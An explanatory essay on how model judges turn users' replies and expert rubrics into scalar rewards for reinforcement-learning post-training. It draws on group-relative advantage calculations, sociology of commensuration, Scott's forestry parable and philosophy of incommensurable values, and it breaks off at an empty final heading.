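# What is lost when model judges turn human responses into scalar rewards

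## How a person's response becomes a training reward

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then shape how it answers in a second stage called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score is a scalar reward, a single number for each answer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often produce that number by checking a result or running tests. Medical advice and letters of complaint can't be checked this way, so developers increasingly use a second language model, called a model judge, to score such answers.

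The judge's score stands in for human judgment. It may summarize what a person wrote after reading the answer, or how the answer compares with criteria that experts or other models wrote beforehand. Both sources are text that contains reasons, conditions and tone, but the training algorithm receives only a single number. What is lost, and whether the loss changes the trained model, depends a good deal on the details of the procedure.

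### From an answer to an update

The model being trained (here called the trained model, and in research papers the policy) receives a prompt and writes an answer. A person responds by replying, correcting, complaining, giving a rating or going quiet. The judge reads the response and produces a verdict, which software converts into a number. The training algorithm then changes the trained model's weights, the numerical settings that determine what it writes, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The changed model writes the next answers, and the process repeats.

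In the last stage, the algorithm uses the answer's tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one after another), the probability of each token, and the reward, but none of the person's words. If someone complains that an answer left out a step, a low reward can make that answer less probable, but the reward alone cannot make the missing step more probable unless the model happens to include it in another answer and scores better for it.

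### Two routes to the number

On the reply route, the judge scores what the person wrote next. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the judge gives +1 if the user says thanks or moves on, −1 if the user asks for a correction or repeats the request, and 0 if the reply doesn't show whether the answer was good. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) uses a finer scale: 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for an answer that missed one part of the request, 0 for wrong, and no verdict if the reaction is unclear. Kongsilp's judge is given the request and the user's reaction, but not the answer. Its scores are also used differently, mainly to select which of the day's attempts the trained model will imitate in the next night's fine-tuning.

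In the rubric approach, no person responds to the model's answer. Instead, a judge model checks it against a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of scientific ones. For each prompt, a strong language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, working from a reference answer. The model being trained, a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, then wrote 16 answers per prompt. A small OpenAI model scored each answer, either by judging each criterion separately and taking a weighted sum or by using the whole rubric to give one overall rating. Human judgment enters such a system before training begins, through the reference answers and decisions about what a rubric should cover, though its role can be small.

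According to *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in the most common arrangement the judge takes one criterion at a time, writes a critique and then writes True or False. The critique may well influence the verdict, but the reward calculation uses only the True or False.

The two routes draw on different knowledge. A person who replies has often tried the answer and may know that the code crashed or that the letter got a refund, which no judge could tell from the text. But they can report only what they noticed. A rubric covers only what its writers thought of, but a judge can apply it to any number of answers, including the fifteen out of sixteen that no user would have the patience to read.

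### Group-relative training

A reward of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing what other answers to the same prompt would have earned. Reinforcement learning therefore compares each reward with a baseline. The method long standard for language models, proximal policy optimization, trains an additional network to estimate that baseline, typically one about as large as the trained model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The trained model writes several answers to one prompt, and the average reward of that group serves as the baseline. In words: take an answer's reward, subtract the group's mean, and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the result for answer i is

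$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This is the group-relative advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it scored above the group's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative. The DeepSeek researchers drew 64 answers per question. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the standard deviation is zero, so implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Each answer's advantage is then zero because its reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that group.

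Zhang and colleagues give an example of a group of eight answers in which six earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is about 0.26. Each of the six gets an advantage of about +0.47, the answer with 0.6 gets −0.28, and the one with 0 gets −2.56. Training therefore makes the 0.6 answer less likely, even though it met most of its criteria, because most of the group scored higher. The top six all get the same advantage, so the reward doesn't favor any of them over the others, even if one is clearer or kinder.

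The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the spread also makes the advantages larger when nearly all answers to a question get similar rewards, because the spread is then small. If every gap in the example were ten times smaller, with six rewards of 0.80, one of 0.78 and one of 0.72, the advantages would be the same apart from the effect of the small constant. The advantages therefore don't reflect whether the worst answer was useless or only slightly weaker than the others.

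The update then works token by token. Let ρ be the probability that the changed model assigns to a token, divided by the probability that the token had when the model wrote the answer. For each token the algorithm tries to raise

$$\min\bigl(\rho A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and ε is a small number, often 0.2. With a positive advantage the algorithm gains by making the token more probable, but only until ρ reaches 1 + ε; with a negative one it gains by making the token less probable, down to 1 − ε. The limits keep a single round of scores from changing the model too much. A separate penalty discourages it from drifting far from a reference copy. In the basic method every token of an answer carries the same advantage, the sound sentences along with the faulty one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in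 *Grad2Reward*, object to exactly this, on the grounds that the judge has processed the whole answer and training keeps only its final verdict.

This scheme is poorly suited to live conversation, because a user normally sees only one answer and there is no group to compare it with. Wang and colleagues therefore use the reward itself as the advantage when they train on replies. A reward of +1 makes the answer more likely and −1 makes it less likely, regardless of what else the model might have written.

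### How the method developed

Model judges came late in a series of substitutes for asking people about every answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which took shape between 2017 and 2022, people compared pairs of answers, and developers trained a reward model, a network that outputs a number, to predict the human choices. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaced some of those people with a language model that compared answers against written principles. MT-Bench (2023), a test of conversational ability, helped popularise "LLM-as-a-judge", the use of a strong model to grade the output of others. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) group Constitutional AI and MT-Bench among the works that turned tacit notions of quality into explicit criteria, at first mostly for evaluation. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as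 the reward itself, while other groups tried checklists for similar purposes. Systems that learn continuously from user replies drew wider attention in 2026, though the idea is older. Kongsilp cites earlier chatbots that extracted training examples from their own conversations.

Current practice mixes these sources. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, automatically verifiable answers and rubrics as forms of reward in post-training, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes rubric rewards as increasingly common where answers have no simple check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), one of the more concrete published accounts, reports rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced its conventional reward models, which needed extensive human annotation, with a judge that works from rubrics. The model being trained acts as this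 judge, and reinforcement learning trains it both to judge and to answer, with only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek uses GRPO to train a series of specialist models in this way, then trains a single final model to reproduce the behaviour of more than ten of them, a step called distillation, so the rubric scores affect the released model indirectly.

The clearest commercial case of learning from live users is Composer, a coding model made by the programming software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes a training cycle that collects billions of tokens of user interaction, converts them into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more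 often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor does not specify whether a language model or a simpler rule decides which messages count as dissatisfied. The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Kongsilp do use a language model to read the replies, but their users are simulated. The use of rubrics is therefore established in large-scale training, while there is less evidence on judges that read real people's replies.

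### Five replies to one answer

Suppose five people ask a model how to cook dried beans for chilli in a slow cooker, and it tells each of them to soak the beans overnight, drain them, and cook them on low for eight hours. This works for many beans, but red kidney beans, the usual choice for chilli, contain a toxin that a slow cooker on low may not destroy, so they need a hard boil first. The five people respond to the answer in different ways. A judge might plausibly give their responses the scores below, using the three values of Wang and colleagues and the five-level scale of Kongsilp.

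| Response | Three-valued score | Five-level score |
|---|---|---|
| Polite correction: "Thanks, that's very clear. I think kidney beans need boiling first, though." | −1 | 20 |
| Angry correction: "You left out the boiling! People get ill from this." | −1 | 0 |
| Thanks from someone who did not notice the error: "Perfect, thank you! They're in the pot." | +1 | 100 |
| An expert's conditional objection: "Fine for chickpeas. If these are red kidney beans, boil them hard before they go in." | −1 | 20 |
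| Silence | 0 | no verdict |

The expert's response scores −1 because the judge is instructed to count any request for a change as negative feedback. The silence has no effect on training in either system. The thank-you fits a pattern that Kongsilp found on a large scale in a test where simulated customers could not see whether the agent had completed their task. In that test, 80% of the attempts that the judge accepted as good were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The judge had read the reactions correctly, but the customers did not know that the agent had failed.

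The rubric route would not involve any of these five people. A judge would check the answer against criteria written in advance, and the missing boil would lower the score only if someone had thought to list it.

### Who is measured

Social scientists studied such conversions long before language models existed, and three of their terms are useful here. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines commensuration as the comparison of different things by a common metric. Legibility, a term associated with the political scientist James C. Scott, is the simplification that lets a distant administrator see and manage something. Reactivity is change in a thing caused by measuring it, which *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) discusses in connection with rankings.

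Officially, the scores measure the trained model, since they are given to its answers and the algorithm uses them to change its behaviour directly. But a judge that reads replies also classifies the people who wrote them as satisfied or dissatisfied, and someone who says thanks out of habit is recorded as a success. The scores can also measure the people who write the grading criteria. Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, trained one model on rubrics written by people and another on rubrics that a model had generated from reference answers. They compared the two on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria by physicians. The models scored 34.8% and 35.9% respectively, and the comparison in effect graded the rubric writers too.

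The trained model, its users and the rubric's writer can all react, but on very different timescales. Training itself changes the model, so the model reacts within a single training run. Users have reason to write differently only after they learn or guess that their replies feed back into the model. The rubric's writer can respond when revising the rubric.

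## Deciding which qualities may share one scale

One cook in the chilli example praised the answer for being clear, and another complained that it was dangerous. Before a judge can score both replies, somebody has to decide that clarity and safety are amounts of the same thing, so that more of one can make up for less of the other. Sociologists have studied how people make such decisions about law schools, rivers and forests, and philosophers have asked whether a single scale is always possible.

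### Qualities into quantities

Espeland and Stevens treat commensuration as work in which people decide which things belong together, which of their features count, and how to express those features in one unit. Each decision discards information, usually most of it. What remains has the same form as everything else on the scale, so people can compare it, add it up and pass it on. In *What's New with Numbers?*, a review of later research, Mennicken and Espeland (2019) stress that measurement depends heavily on its first step, classification, which is a negotiated agreement about what is being measured. Ratings and rankings are measurements of measurements, and they often circulate far from the people who produced them.

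The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools by a weighted sum of measures such as reputation, entrants' test scores and graduates' employment. At one time it ranked Yale first and the University of New Mexico ninety-ninth. The 98-place gap doesn't show that New Mexico trains more Native American lawyers than any other law school. It also doesn't measure how much the schools differ in quality, because ranks give only an order, and the schools in places 40 and 60 may be nearly identical. The sociologist Michael Sauder, who studied the ranking with Espeland, says in the interview with Ossandón and colleagues that a dean might teach people to ignore a change of one place and take notice of a change of ten.

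In that interview, Espeland traces the trouble to the magazine's early decision to apply one formula to all law schools, even though their missions differed. Some schools existed to train lawyers for public service or to bring in people whom the profession had kept out, and they fell in the rankings for doing this well.

Putting two qualities on one scale turns a difference of kind into a difference of amount. The foreword *What Numbers Do* observes that people who know a number find it hard not to think in quantities, and that more usually counts as better, with few exceptions such as telephone numbers and street addresses. Group-relative training builds this kind of comparison into the algorithm, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If an unsafe answer and a long-winded one both score below the average, the update distinguishes them only by how far below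 it they are.

### Who sets the scale and who refuses it

Espeland and Stevens analyse commensuration as a form of power. Those who choose the scale decide what other people can see and argue about. People whose concerns it leaves out must restate them in the scale's terms or have them count for nothing. The choice is also hard to challenge later, since a finished number looks impersonal. In the interview with Ossandón and colleagues, Espeland explains part of this difficulty with a term from organization theory, "uncertainty absorption". The people who make an evaluation know how doubtful it was, but it looks more factual the further it travels from them. Something similar happens when a model judge's verdict is passed to the training algorithm. The judge's critique may contain a paragraph of doubt about whether a response meets a criterion, but if the verdict is True, the algorithm receives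 the same 1 as it would in an obvious case.

People who refuse to put something on a common scale may call it incommensurable because they think no common unit exists, but often they mean that accepting one would damage the thing. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that someone willing to name a price for giving up a friend doesn't understand what a friend is. Espeland studied a case in Arizona, where federal planners wanted to build the Orme Dam and flood much of a Yavapai reservation. The planners could put a price on the land, but the Yavapai refused to sell because they saw it as part of who they were. They were making a claim about how others ought to treat the land, which a better estimate of its price would not have addressed.

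A chatbot user who has just written about a death in the family might similarly resent being asked to rate the reply from one to five, even if the reply was good. A low rating would misrepresent their opinion of the reply, while a high one would leave out their objection to being asked.

### The forester's tree

The best-known account of how a single number can affect the thing it measures is Scott's (1998) history of scientific forestry in *Seeing Like a State*. Officials in Prussia and Saxony developed this kind of forestry between about 1765 and 1800. Scott says, with slight exaggeration, that the crown's interest in its forests was reduced to one number, the yearly revenue their timber could yield. That number left out the leaves villagers fed to cattle, the fruit they ate, the bark they used for medicine and the sap they made into resin. It also left out nearly all the plants and animals,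 except game for the royal hunt.

Foresters used to divide a forest into as many equal plots as a tree took years to grow, and cut one plot a year. But maps were poor and the valuable large trees grew unevenly, so the income was hard to predict, and officials were becoming alarmed by a shortage of wood. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann tried to improve on this method by counting trees. Assistants walked abreast through a sample plot chosen as typical, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and marked every tree with the matching nail. Subtracting the nails left over from the number they started with gave the number of trees of each size. Foresters could then estimate the timber in the whole forest and, with assumed prices, its revenue.

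Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, would contain at each size, and checked the figures against real trees. Foresters could use the resulting tables to estimate stock, growth and yield. A distant official could now understand the state of the forest, though the forest itself had not yet changed.

Then the foresters began to make the forest resemble the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Crews with little training could follow written rules in such a forest, merchants could buy logs of uniform size, and experimenters could test a fertilizer with most other conditions held constant. The Norway spruce, which is hardy, fast-growing and valuable, came to cover large areas. The first crop was a great commercial success. Peasants lost grazing, food,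 firewood and medicines, but the accounts never included these losses.

A crop of trees could take eighty years to mature, and the damage to the timber itself became clear only after foresters had planted the second crop. A forestry expert whom Scott quotes put the production loss at 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first generation apparently grew so well because it used up soil that the old mixed forest had built over a long period. Without fallen wood and litter, the soil became thinner. Pests that specialized in spruce multiplied, and storms flattened stands in which every tree was the same height. Foresters kept planting spruce and responded to the damage with what they called forest hygiene. They put up nesting boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees, and schoolchildren tended ant colonies that the foresters had brought in.

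Scott uses this history as a parable and relies largely on another historian's research for the facts. Some of the evidence is weaker than the story's fame suggests. The 20 to 30% figure compares later spruce with earlier spruce, so it doesn't establish that the later plantations produced less timber than the mixed forests, many of which were already badly overcut. Scott also connects the decline with the word *Waldsterben* (forest death), but Germans came to use that word widely in the 1980s for damage they blamed mainly on air pollution.

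The forestry parable describes two kinds of loss. The peasants lost things that the crown had never wanted from the forest. The crown lost timber, the one thing it was counting, because timber depended on soil and insects that it was not counting. A developer who cares only about the score can ignore the first kind of loss but not the second. Training resembles the later stage of German forestry because the algorithm changes the model to fit the scores, but training is much faster. A developer can measure an omitted quality within days of a training run, if anyone thinks to measure it, whereas a forester had to wait for trees to grow. Developers still have to find out for each task whether the qualities that a reward omits support the ones it includes, as soil supports timber.

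### Scott and his critics

Scott argues that the great disasters of state planning needed four things together: a society made legible, a faith in remaking it by design, an authoritarian state willing to force the design through, and a population too weak to resist. Legibility supplies only the capacity to remake society, so in his account simplification does not always end badly. He also denies romanticizing local custom, and says that practical knowledge is often bound up with domination and exclusion.

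The economist Brad DeLong raised a different objection. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), he praised Scott's book and placed it at the end of a long campaign by the Austrian school of economics against central planning. But he argued that Scott was a follower of the economist Friedrich Hayek who would not admit it, and that this denial led him to believe, mistakenly, that markets also harm freedom. Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, replied that Scott does have reasons for disagreeing with Hayek, some of them compelling, though he should have explained them more fully. The main reason given in Scott's book is that markets turn quality into quantity through price, and that large companies impose uniformity much as states do, except that companies' simplifications have to be profitable.

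The disagreement between Hayek and Scott bears on rewards because a price is also a scalar, and Hayek thought it was an advantage that prices carry so little information. In a 1945 essay, he explained that when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. *Markets and Metis*, a paper that compares the two writers, finds that both worried about the knowledge planners lose when they try to see everything at once. Hayek concluded that prices were indispensable, while Scott concluded that markets cause distortions of their own.

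A reward is a less useful signal than the price of tin. A manufacturer who sees the price rise knows the factory, and can work out where tin is essential and where aluminium will do. A training algorithm that receives a low reward has no such way to find a missing step. Prices also come from the choices of many people who each lose money when they make mistakes, while a judge loses nothing by assigning the wrong reward. Replies from users fall somewhere in between. A user who writes that the code crashed has the kind of local knowledge Hayek valued, but one who says thanks out of politeness loses nothing by being inaccurate.

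Another objection is that Scott chose failures. In a debate about the book, Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, suggested that standardization by states may have helped the Industrial Revolution. It also noted that businesses have found the American Social Security number useful, though it is threatening in some ways. Scott's book is good evidence of how simplification can cause a loss, but judging how often it does would require comparing simplifications that went wrong with those that went right, which the book was not designed to do.

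### Values that may not fit on any scale

The magazine's ranking omits New Mexico's record in training Native American lawyers, but an editor could add it, just as a forester could add soil depth to the tables. When someone says that a particular scale leaves out something important, they are pointing to this kind of omission, and the usual remedy is a better scale. The claim that no scale could do the job, whatever criteria it included, is much stronger.

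The philosopher Ruth Chang calls values "incommensurable" when they lack a common unit, and items "incomparable" when no comparison holds between them, whether better, worse or equal. Incommensurable values don't imply incomparable items. Mozart was more creative than a hack painter, for example, even though creativity has no unit. Chang uses such lopsided cases to show that comparing different kinds of achievement is often easy, though it becomes hard when both items are good.

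Suppose someone writes to a model that their father has weeks to live and asks what will happen. Answer A explains the likely course of the illness plainly and in order. Answer B is less informative but gentler, and helps the writer think about what to say to their father. Many people would judge that neither is better. Philosophers test whether two such options are equally good by slightly improving one of them. Let A+ be A with the number of a good hospice helpline added, which makes it better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. But adding a helpline number doesn't seem to settle the choice between frankness and gentleness, so A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

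Raz and others took arguments like this as a sign of incomparability. In 2002, Chang proposed a fourth relation, parity, in which two items are comparable although neither is better, worse or equal. Her argument starts from a hack painter who is clearly comparable with Mozart. Suppose the painter's work improves by small steps until it equals Michelangelo's. It seems odd that one small step should make comparison impossible. She concludes that Michelangelo and Mozart are comparable, though neither is better and they aren't equal.

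The weak point in the small-improvement argument is the judgment that A+ is not better than B. One of the answers may be better even though people can't tell which. In that case, a complete scale exists and a judge that gets the order wrong is mistaken. John Broome argues instead that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and that in the middle range there is no definite fact about which item is better. Philosophers have not settled this, so the claim that a single scale is impossible in principle rests on a disputed step, even if the examples are persuasive.

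If the step holds, single scores cannot reproduce the judgments that A+ is better than A and that neither is better or worse than B. If the judge gives A and B the same score, any score that places A+ above A also places it above B. If the judge gives them different scores, it ranks one above the other. Two scores per answer can reproduce the judgments if one answer counts as better only when it is ahead on both. For example, if A scores 7 for information and 4 for comfort, B scores 5 and 6, and A+ scores 7.1 and 4.1, then A+ is better than A, but neither is better or worse than B.

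Group-relative training magnifies the loss. Averaging the two numbers gives A and B 5.5 each and A+ 5.6. If those three answers form a group, the standard deviation is about 0.047, so A+ receives an advantage of +1.41, and A and B receive −0.71 each. The algorithm pushes down the gentle answer as hard as the frank one without the helpline, all because of a tenth of a point. A developer could avoid this by treating differences that small as ties, but then training would never reward small improvements.

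Priorities that allow no trade-off cause a different problem. Under a lexical ordering, a judge compares two answers on safety first and considers helpfulness only to break a tie, just as words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only when their first letters match. A single number can reproduce this ordering when the number of grades is limited. For example, if safety is graded in whole numbers from 0 to 5 and helpfulness from 0 to 10, then 11 times the safety grade plus the helpfulness grade always ranks the safer answer first. If both qualities vary continuously, no such number exists, as the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954. Each level of safety would need its own separate stretch of the number line to hold all the levels of helpfulness. Every stretch would contain at least one fraction, but there are more levels of safety than fractions.

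Even with grades, the imitation fails under uncertainty. An answer with helpfulness 10 and a 1% chance of scoring 4 for safety instead of 5 has an average reward of 64.89. An answer with helpfulness 9 that is certain to score 5 for safety gets 64, so training favours the risky one. Multiplying safety by 1,000 would reverse that result, but training would still favour a 1-in-2,000 risk in exchange for one more point of helpfulness. The large multiplier also weakens training on helpfulness. In a group of eight where one answer falls a grade short on safety, the standard deviation rises to about 330. A full point of helpfulness then moves an answer's advantage by only 0.003, so the model learns almost nothing about being helpful from the other seven answers.

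### When a scalar reward can express a goal

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which conditions someone's preferences must meet for this to be true. Four of the conditions come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and the fifth concerns time.

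| Condition | Meaning | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is preferred or they are equally good | Treating the frank and the gentle answer as neither better, worse nor equal |
| Transitivity | If P is at least as good as Q, and Q as R, then P is at least as good as R | Preferring P to Q for accuracy, Q to R for kindness, and R to P for brevity |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred | Wanting a variety of defensible answers to reach the public, and not one answer every time |
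| Continuity | If P is better than Q and Q better than R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q | Refusing any risk to safety, however small, for any gain in style |
| Consistency over time | Putting the same first step before two futures may scale the preference between them but not otherwise alter it | Wanting a conversation to continue in whichever language it began |

If all five hold, and only then, there is a reward r and a discount γ such that the value u of a first step t followed by a future h is

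$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and the person prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected u. The discount may differ from step to step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already found particular failures in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). On a simple grid, for example, no reward that depends only on the current position and move can express the goal of always going in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

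The condition about time matters less for systems in this field than for robots, because a judge that reads a whole answer can check whether the last sentence is in the same language as the first. If each turn of a long conversation gets its own reward, the judge also needs to see the earlier turns to make such checks. Completeness and continuity can fail within a single answer, as in the hospice and safety examples. Independence also fails, and users might notice. The expected reward of a mixture of answers is the average of their rewards, so it can never exceed that of the best single answer. A developer who wants variety therefore needs something other than a reward for each answer to produce it.

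A parallel debate began when Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is Enough* that maximizing a reward in a rich environment could account for intelligence and all its abilities. In their example, a squirrel that only minimizes hunger still needs to see, climb, remember where the nuts are and plan for winter. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* that animals have several drives that no single signal adequately represents. They argued that an agent that keeps its objectives separate can adapt when its users' priorities change, without relearning everything, and that a weighted sum can never select certain compromises, whatever the weights. Their main concern was safety. They thought that even if one number could produce intelligence, relying on it to align a system with human values carried unacceptable risks.

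The two sides are partly answering different questions. The squirrel example shows how many abilities one goal can produce, but not that the goal is a good summary of everything people want from a squirrel or a model. Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable reward exists when their conditions hold, but a particular judge may not have found it. For example, a person's preferences about how to cook beans may meet all five conditions, yet a rubric that omits the hard boil will still reward an unsafe recipe.

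### The case for numbers

Without a common scale, measurement is often left to somebody's discretion. Scott describes the local measures of early modern Europe, when a *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. Many of these measures suited local purposes well. A farmer who reports a rice harvest of between four and seven baskets tells a neighbour more about risk than one who reports an average of 5.6. But local measures also allowed lords who could not openly raise their dues to lend grain in a small basket and demand repayment in a larger one, a practice that a fixed litre prevented.

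In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to strict quantification when outsiders distrust their judgment, because a rule that anyone can check leaves less room for favours. His cases include US Army engineers, who developed elaborate cost-benefit calculations while railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked their projects. Figures were also used against favouritism in antiquity. Mennicken and Espeland recall that Cicero, prosecuting the governor Verres for corruption in 70 BC, asked the audience to put up with some tedious figures because they proved how much Verres had made from tax collection. They add that Cicero's arithmetic was suspect, so the example also shows how persuasive a doubtful number can be.

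Numbers let people compare things they could never examine side by side. Hauser (2016) says in *Comparable metrics* that standard measures in social statistics create common understanding and let evidence accumulate, but necessarily lose information, which is especially harmful when comparing populations. Developers of language models rely on the same tradeoff, because no one can read 20,000 pairs of medical answers and remember whether the new model was better than the old. Scores also let researchers check the judge, for example by submitting the same advice in formal English and in dialect and seeing whether the score changes. This would be much harder to establish from two pages of commentary.

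The remaining argument for comparing qualities is that refusing to do so doesn't avoid the choice. Any answer to the person whose father is dying trades frankness against gentleness, even if no one has written down how. Writing the trade-off down lets people challenge it, but how easily depends on the form of the score. A doctor who sees a weighted rubric can object that a warning about toxins counts for less than a friendly tone. A single overall rating, which Gunjal and colleagues also tried, still trades safety against tone, but it gives the doctor no weights to object to.

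## Reading a reply: what a verdict of good, bad or neutral leaves out

When a judge scores people's replies, its instructions determine which differences between replies affect the reward, and there are no weights for a doctor to object to. In OpenClaw-RL, for example, Wang and colleagues tell the judge not to treat a request for a change as a neutral new instruction.

### Two replies, one verdict

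To find what a verdict leaves out, take two replies that differ in one respect and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose a tenant asks a model to write a letter demanding the return of a deposit. Under Wang and colleagues' instructions, a judge would probably score the tenant's possible reactions like this:

| Difference | One reaction | Another reaction | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Rewrite it, it's too long." | "Rewrite it, it sounds rude." | −1 and −1 |
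| Part of the answer | "Change the opening." | "Change the last line." | −1 and −1 |
| Correction wanted | "The deadline is wrong." | "The deadline should be 14 days." | −1 and −1 |
| Intensity | "Could you make it a touch warmer?" | "Useless. Start again." | −1 and −1 |
| Expertise | "I don't think that's the law." | "I'm a housing lawyer, and that isn't the law." | −1 and −1 |
| Condition | "Great, that'll do for a draft." | "Great, I've posted it." | +1 and +1 |
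| Courtesy | "Thank you!" from a delighted tenant | "Thank you!" from a disappointed one | +1 and +1 |
| Irony | "Brilliant, he'll love that," meant sincerely | The same words, meant sarcastically | +1, then +1 or −1 |
| Silence | The tenant posts the letter and leaves | The tenant gives up and leaves | None |

Wang and colleagues distinguish a reply's evaluative content (how good the answer was) from its directive content (how the answer should have differed). The verdict records only whether the evaluation was good, bad or neutral. It drops all the directive content: the reason, the part of the letter the reply was about, and the correction. It also drops how strongly the tenant felt and how much they know about housing law. A finer scale can recover some of the intensity. Kongsilp's judge, for example, would probably give "Useless" a 0 and the request for warmth a higher score. But no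 quality score can show that a reply was about the last line of the letter.

A verdict of good, bad or neutral doesn't show which words of an answer were at fault, and in the basic method every word gets the same reward. A model can often infer from the user's reply which words were at fault. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability a model gave to each word of an answer before and after it read the user's next message. When the user asked for a more formal email, "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" became much less probable. When the user instead asked for 27 times 4, the probabilities hardly changed. A single score for a whole conversation is even coarser, because it doesn't show which turn earned it. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a second model that infers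 each turn's share from the final score. In one simulated maths lesson, it gave most credit to the tutor's first response, which had cleared up an ambiguity.

Users often don't reply to a model's answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on WildFeedback, a set of about 20,000 conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Even in this set, about 6,000 conversations ended after the model's first answer, so the training data come only from people who replied.

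The rules for +1 and 0 can overlap. Wang and colleagues' judge gives +1 when a user moves on, but 0 for an unrelated follow-up that neither confirms nor denies success. If the tenant next asks for a pasta recipe, either rule could apply. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and its figures imply that roughly 70% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. If a judge applied the same rule to all of these, the choice of rule would determine whether most answers scored +1 or 0.

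### How much a verdict can carry

Information theory measures messages in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A three-way verdict can carry at most log₂ 3 bits, about 1.58, and it reaches that maximum only if all three values are equally common. Peng and colleagues classified about 82% of their sample as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. With those shares, the average verdict carries

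$$0.82\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.82}+0.17\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.17}+0.01\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.01}\approx 0.74\text{ bits}$$

A written reply can easily contain a hundred times as much information as a verdict of good, bad or neutral, but that doesn't make it a hundred times as important. Bits measure how far a message narrows down the possibilities, not how much depends on the answer. A smoke alarm carries far less than one bit on an average day because it is nearly always silent, even though lives can depend on it. A tenant's long complaint about the typeface matters less than "wrong landlord", though it contains more information.

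A more useful measure is how much better a model does when it receives what the verdict leaves out. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, came close to measuring this. They took answers to difficult questions, many about programming and mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. Gemini also wrote three versions of a user's feedback: that the answer was wrong, what was wrong with it, and how to fix it. Two models then tried to repair the answers.

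The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fixed 49.2% of the errors without feedback, 59.5% when told only that something was wrong, 65.9% when told what the problem was and 80.8% when told how to fix it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding figures were 86.3%, 89.7%, 92.8% and 95.6%. For both models, the verdict alone produced about a third of the improvement that an explanation of the fix did.

That third may not carry over to training. The models in this test could read the verdict and recheck the answer for mistakes, whereas in reinforcement learning a −1 only makes the old answer less probable. The feedback was also unusually reliable, because the model that wrote it had planted the error. Real users sometimes misdiagnose a problem, and a detailed but mistaken correction could do more harm than a complaint with no details.

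### Scores and hints in OpenClaw-RL

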